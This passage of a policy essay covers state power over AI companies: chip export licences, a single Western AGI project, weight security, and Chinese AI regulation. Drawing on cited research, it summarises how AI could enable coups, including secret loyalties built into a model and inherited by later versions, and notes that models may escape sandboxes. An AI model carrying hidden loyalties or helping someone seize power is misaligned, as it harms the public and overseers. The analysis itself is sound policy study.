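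Judge Lin's distinction is a good one. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, which leaves both sides free to act on their principles. When it also tries to stop others from dealing with the supplier, the next company will have to weigh its principles against its survival. The department could use the same power against a company that refused to release a model it thought unsafe. Emil Michael, who led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, is now designing the system through which AI companies report their accidents to the government.

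### Export licences for chips

Frontier developers everywhere depend on advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the best of these chips to China. In Anthropic's June essay on its policy proposals, Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead in AI. He wants to tighten them, share chips freely among democracies that adopt common safety rules, and use the benefits of joining this group to attract other countries, as the ozone treaty did.

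The government has also used export licences to raise money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. That December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip in return for 25%. If officials sell permission to export, they cannot also exchange that permission for safety commitments, and each sale gives them a financial reason to approve the next.

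Controls can also encourage the target country to do without American products. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips made for China, because they wanted domestic manufacturers to supply them instead. A plan that keeps China permanently behind would also repeat the mistake of the Baruch Plan, which asked the Soviet Union to accept an American lead. Amodei hopes China would eventually join, but its leaders would have to believe that members would share the technology.

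### From inspectors to a single state project

A government that wanted more control of AI companies could take it in stages.

| Degree of control | What the state gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Information about models before release | Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants |
| Approval of customers | A say in who uses a model | GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 |
| Part-ownership | A financial stake and sometimes a vote | The US government's 10% of the chipmaker Intel, since August 2025 |
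| Companies as contractors | Choice of goals, secrecy and pace | American nuclear weapons plants after 1946 |
| A single state project | Every important decision | The Manhattan Project |

The last two would probably need Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the price of its first public shares. Gaining control through contracts would be much cheaper than buying the company.

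Supporters of a single project expect it to end the race between American companies. The race model illustrates how much that might help. Suppose two American companies are 0.05 apart in capability, a Chinese developer is 0.2 behind the leader, and enmity is 0.5. The second American company limits the leader's safety level to 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. If the two companies merge, the Chinese developer becomes the closest competitor, and the limit rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4.

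But China might see a merged project under military control as a threat. If enmity then rose to 1, the safety level would fall back to 0.2. If China also spent enough to halve the American lead, it would fall to 0.1, and the merger would have brought no gain in safety. The merger's effect therefore depends on how China would react, which the model cannot predict.

The other main argument is better security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an institute that advises the US government, concluded that companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable states and would need help from national security agencies. A single project would also have fewer places to guard. If five companies each had a 10% chance of losing their weights to a spy, there would be a 41% chance of at least one theft, so a single project would be safer if its own risk was below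 41%. But it would hold the best of everyone's work, and foreign spies would concentrate on it.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They were unsure whether a single project would improve security or slow the race with China, but they were confident that it would concentrate power, and on balance they thought it was a bad idea. Several companies can at least expose one another's failures, and customers and governments can switch to another company, as the Pentagon did.

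A state project might also lose many of the people it needed. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many of those educated in China would struggle to get a security clearance. Other researchers would not want to work in secret for much less than they earn now, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together.

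Security is the most convincing argument for state involvement, but it does not require a takeover. Intelligence agencies can help companies vet staff and defend their networks while the companies stay private. Ending the domestic race requires authority over all the developers, but a regulator that could limit everyone's pace, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, would also have that authority.

### AI and the seizure of power

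The case against a state project becomes stronger if AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. A ruler who wants to break the law has always needed many people's help, and some of them may refuse or expose the plan. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%.

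In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that later versions inherit as each trains the next. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist. The danger comes from chief executives as well as presidents, but a single state project would put the best models and the armed forces under the same person.

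Amodei takes a similar view in the June essay. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and cites the East India Company, a business that came to rule much of India. His proposals include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and a legal body that could switch such weapons off. He would also stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk. He thinks anyone the government acts against should have access to AI as capable as the government's own. He wants officials to be able to block dangerous models, but only for four kinds of risk and with protection against political favouritism.

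These limits would protect everyone, including Anthropic, which had already spent months in court against the administration. Enforcing them would be harder than writing them, because the government would have to restrain itself. Davidson and colleagues would therefore also rely on the models, training them to refuse to help with a coup and letting several independent groups check them for hidden loyalties. A company that obeyed a demand for "any lawful use" could still take these steps if the law clearly defined a coup, but a president attempting one would say that his orders were lawful.

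Government and AI companies can also support each other when they are supposed to act as checks. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation won OpenAI gentler treatment. But when officials decide case by case what each company may sell and to whom, companies have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the president, who stands to benefit from the arrangement.

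### State power over AI companies in China

The Chinese government already has most of the powers that American officials have had to improvise. In November 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant from listing on the stock market, days after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators in a speech. State bodies own 1% stakes, which can come with a board seat, in important subsidiaries of several internet companies, including ByteDance. No Chinese AI company could expect to win a dispute like Anthropic's in court.

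China also licenses AI in a limited sense. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot or similar service to the public. The technical standard for these assessments, first issued in 2024, lists 31 risks and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Most of the risks concern what the model says, such as content that undermines the political system, discriminates or reveals private information. A model could pass all these tests and still be able to escape from a sandbox. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only for its own research.

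Chinese officials have paid more attention to the risk of losing control of AI since 2025. In April of that year, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. In September, a standards body under the internet regulator published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses the risks that AI could escape human control or help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 commits the state to monitoring and supervising AI risks more closely, but leaves the details to later rules.

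The Chinese government has used its influence mostly to spread AI faster. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it wants AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It has also let DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of their best models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. Chinese leaders could order a pause tomorrow and every company would obey. They have chosen speed for much the same reason as Trump, who did not want to hinder the US lead in AI.
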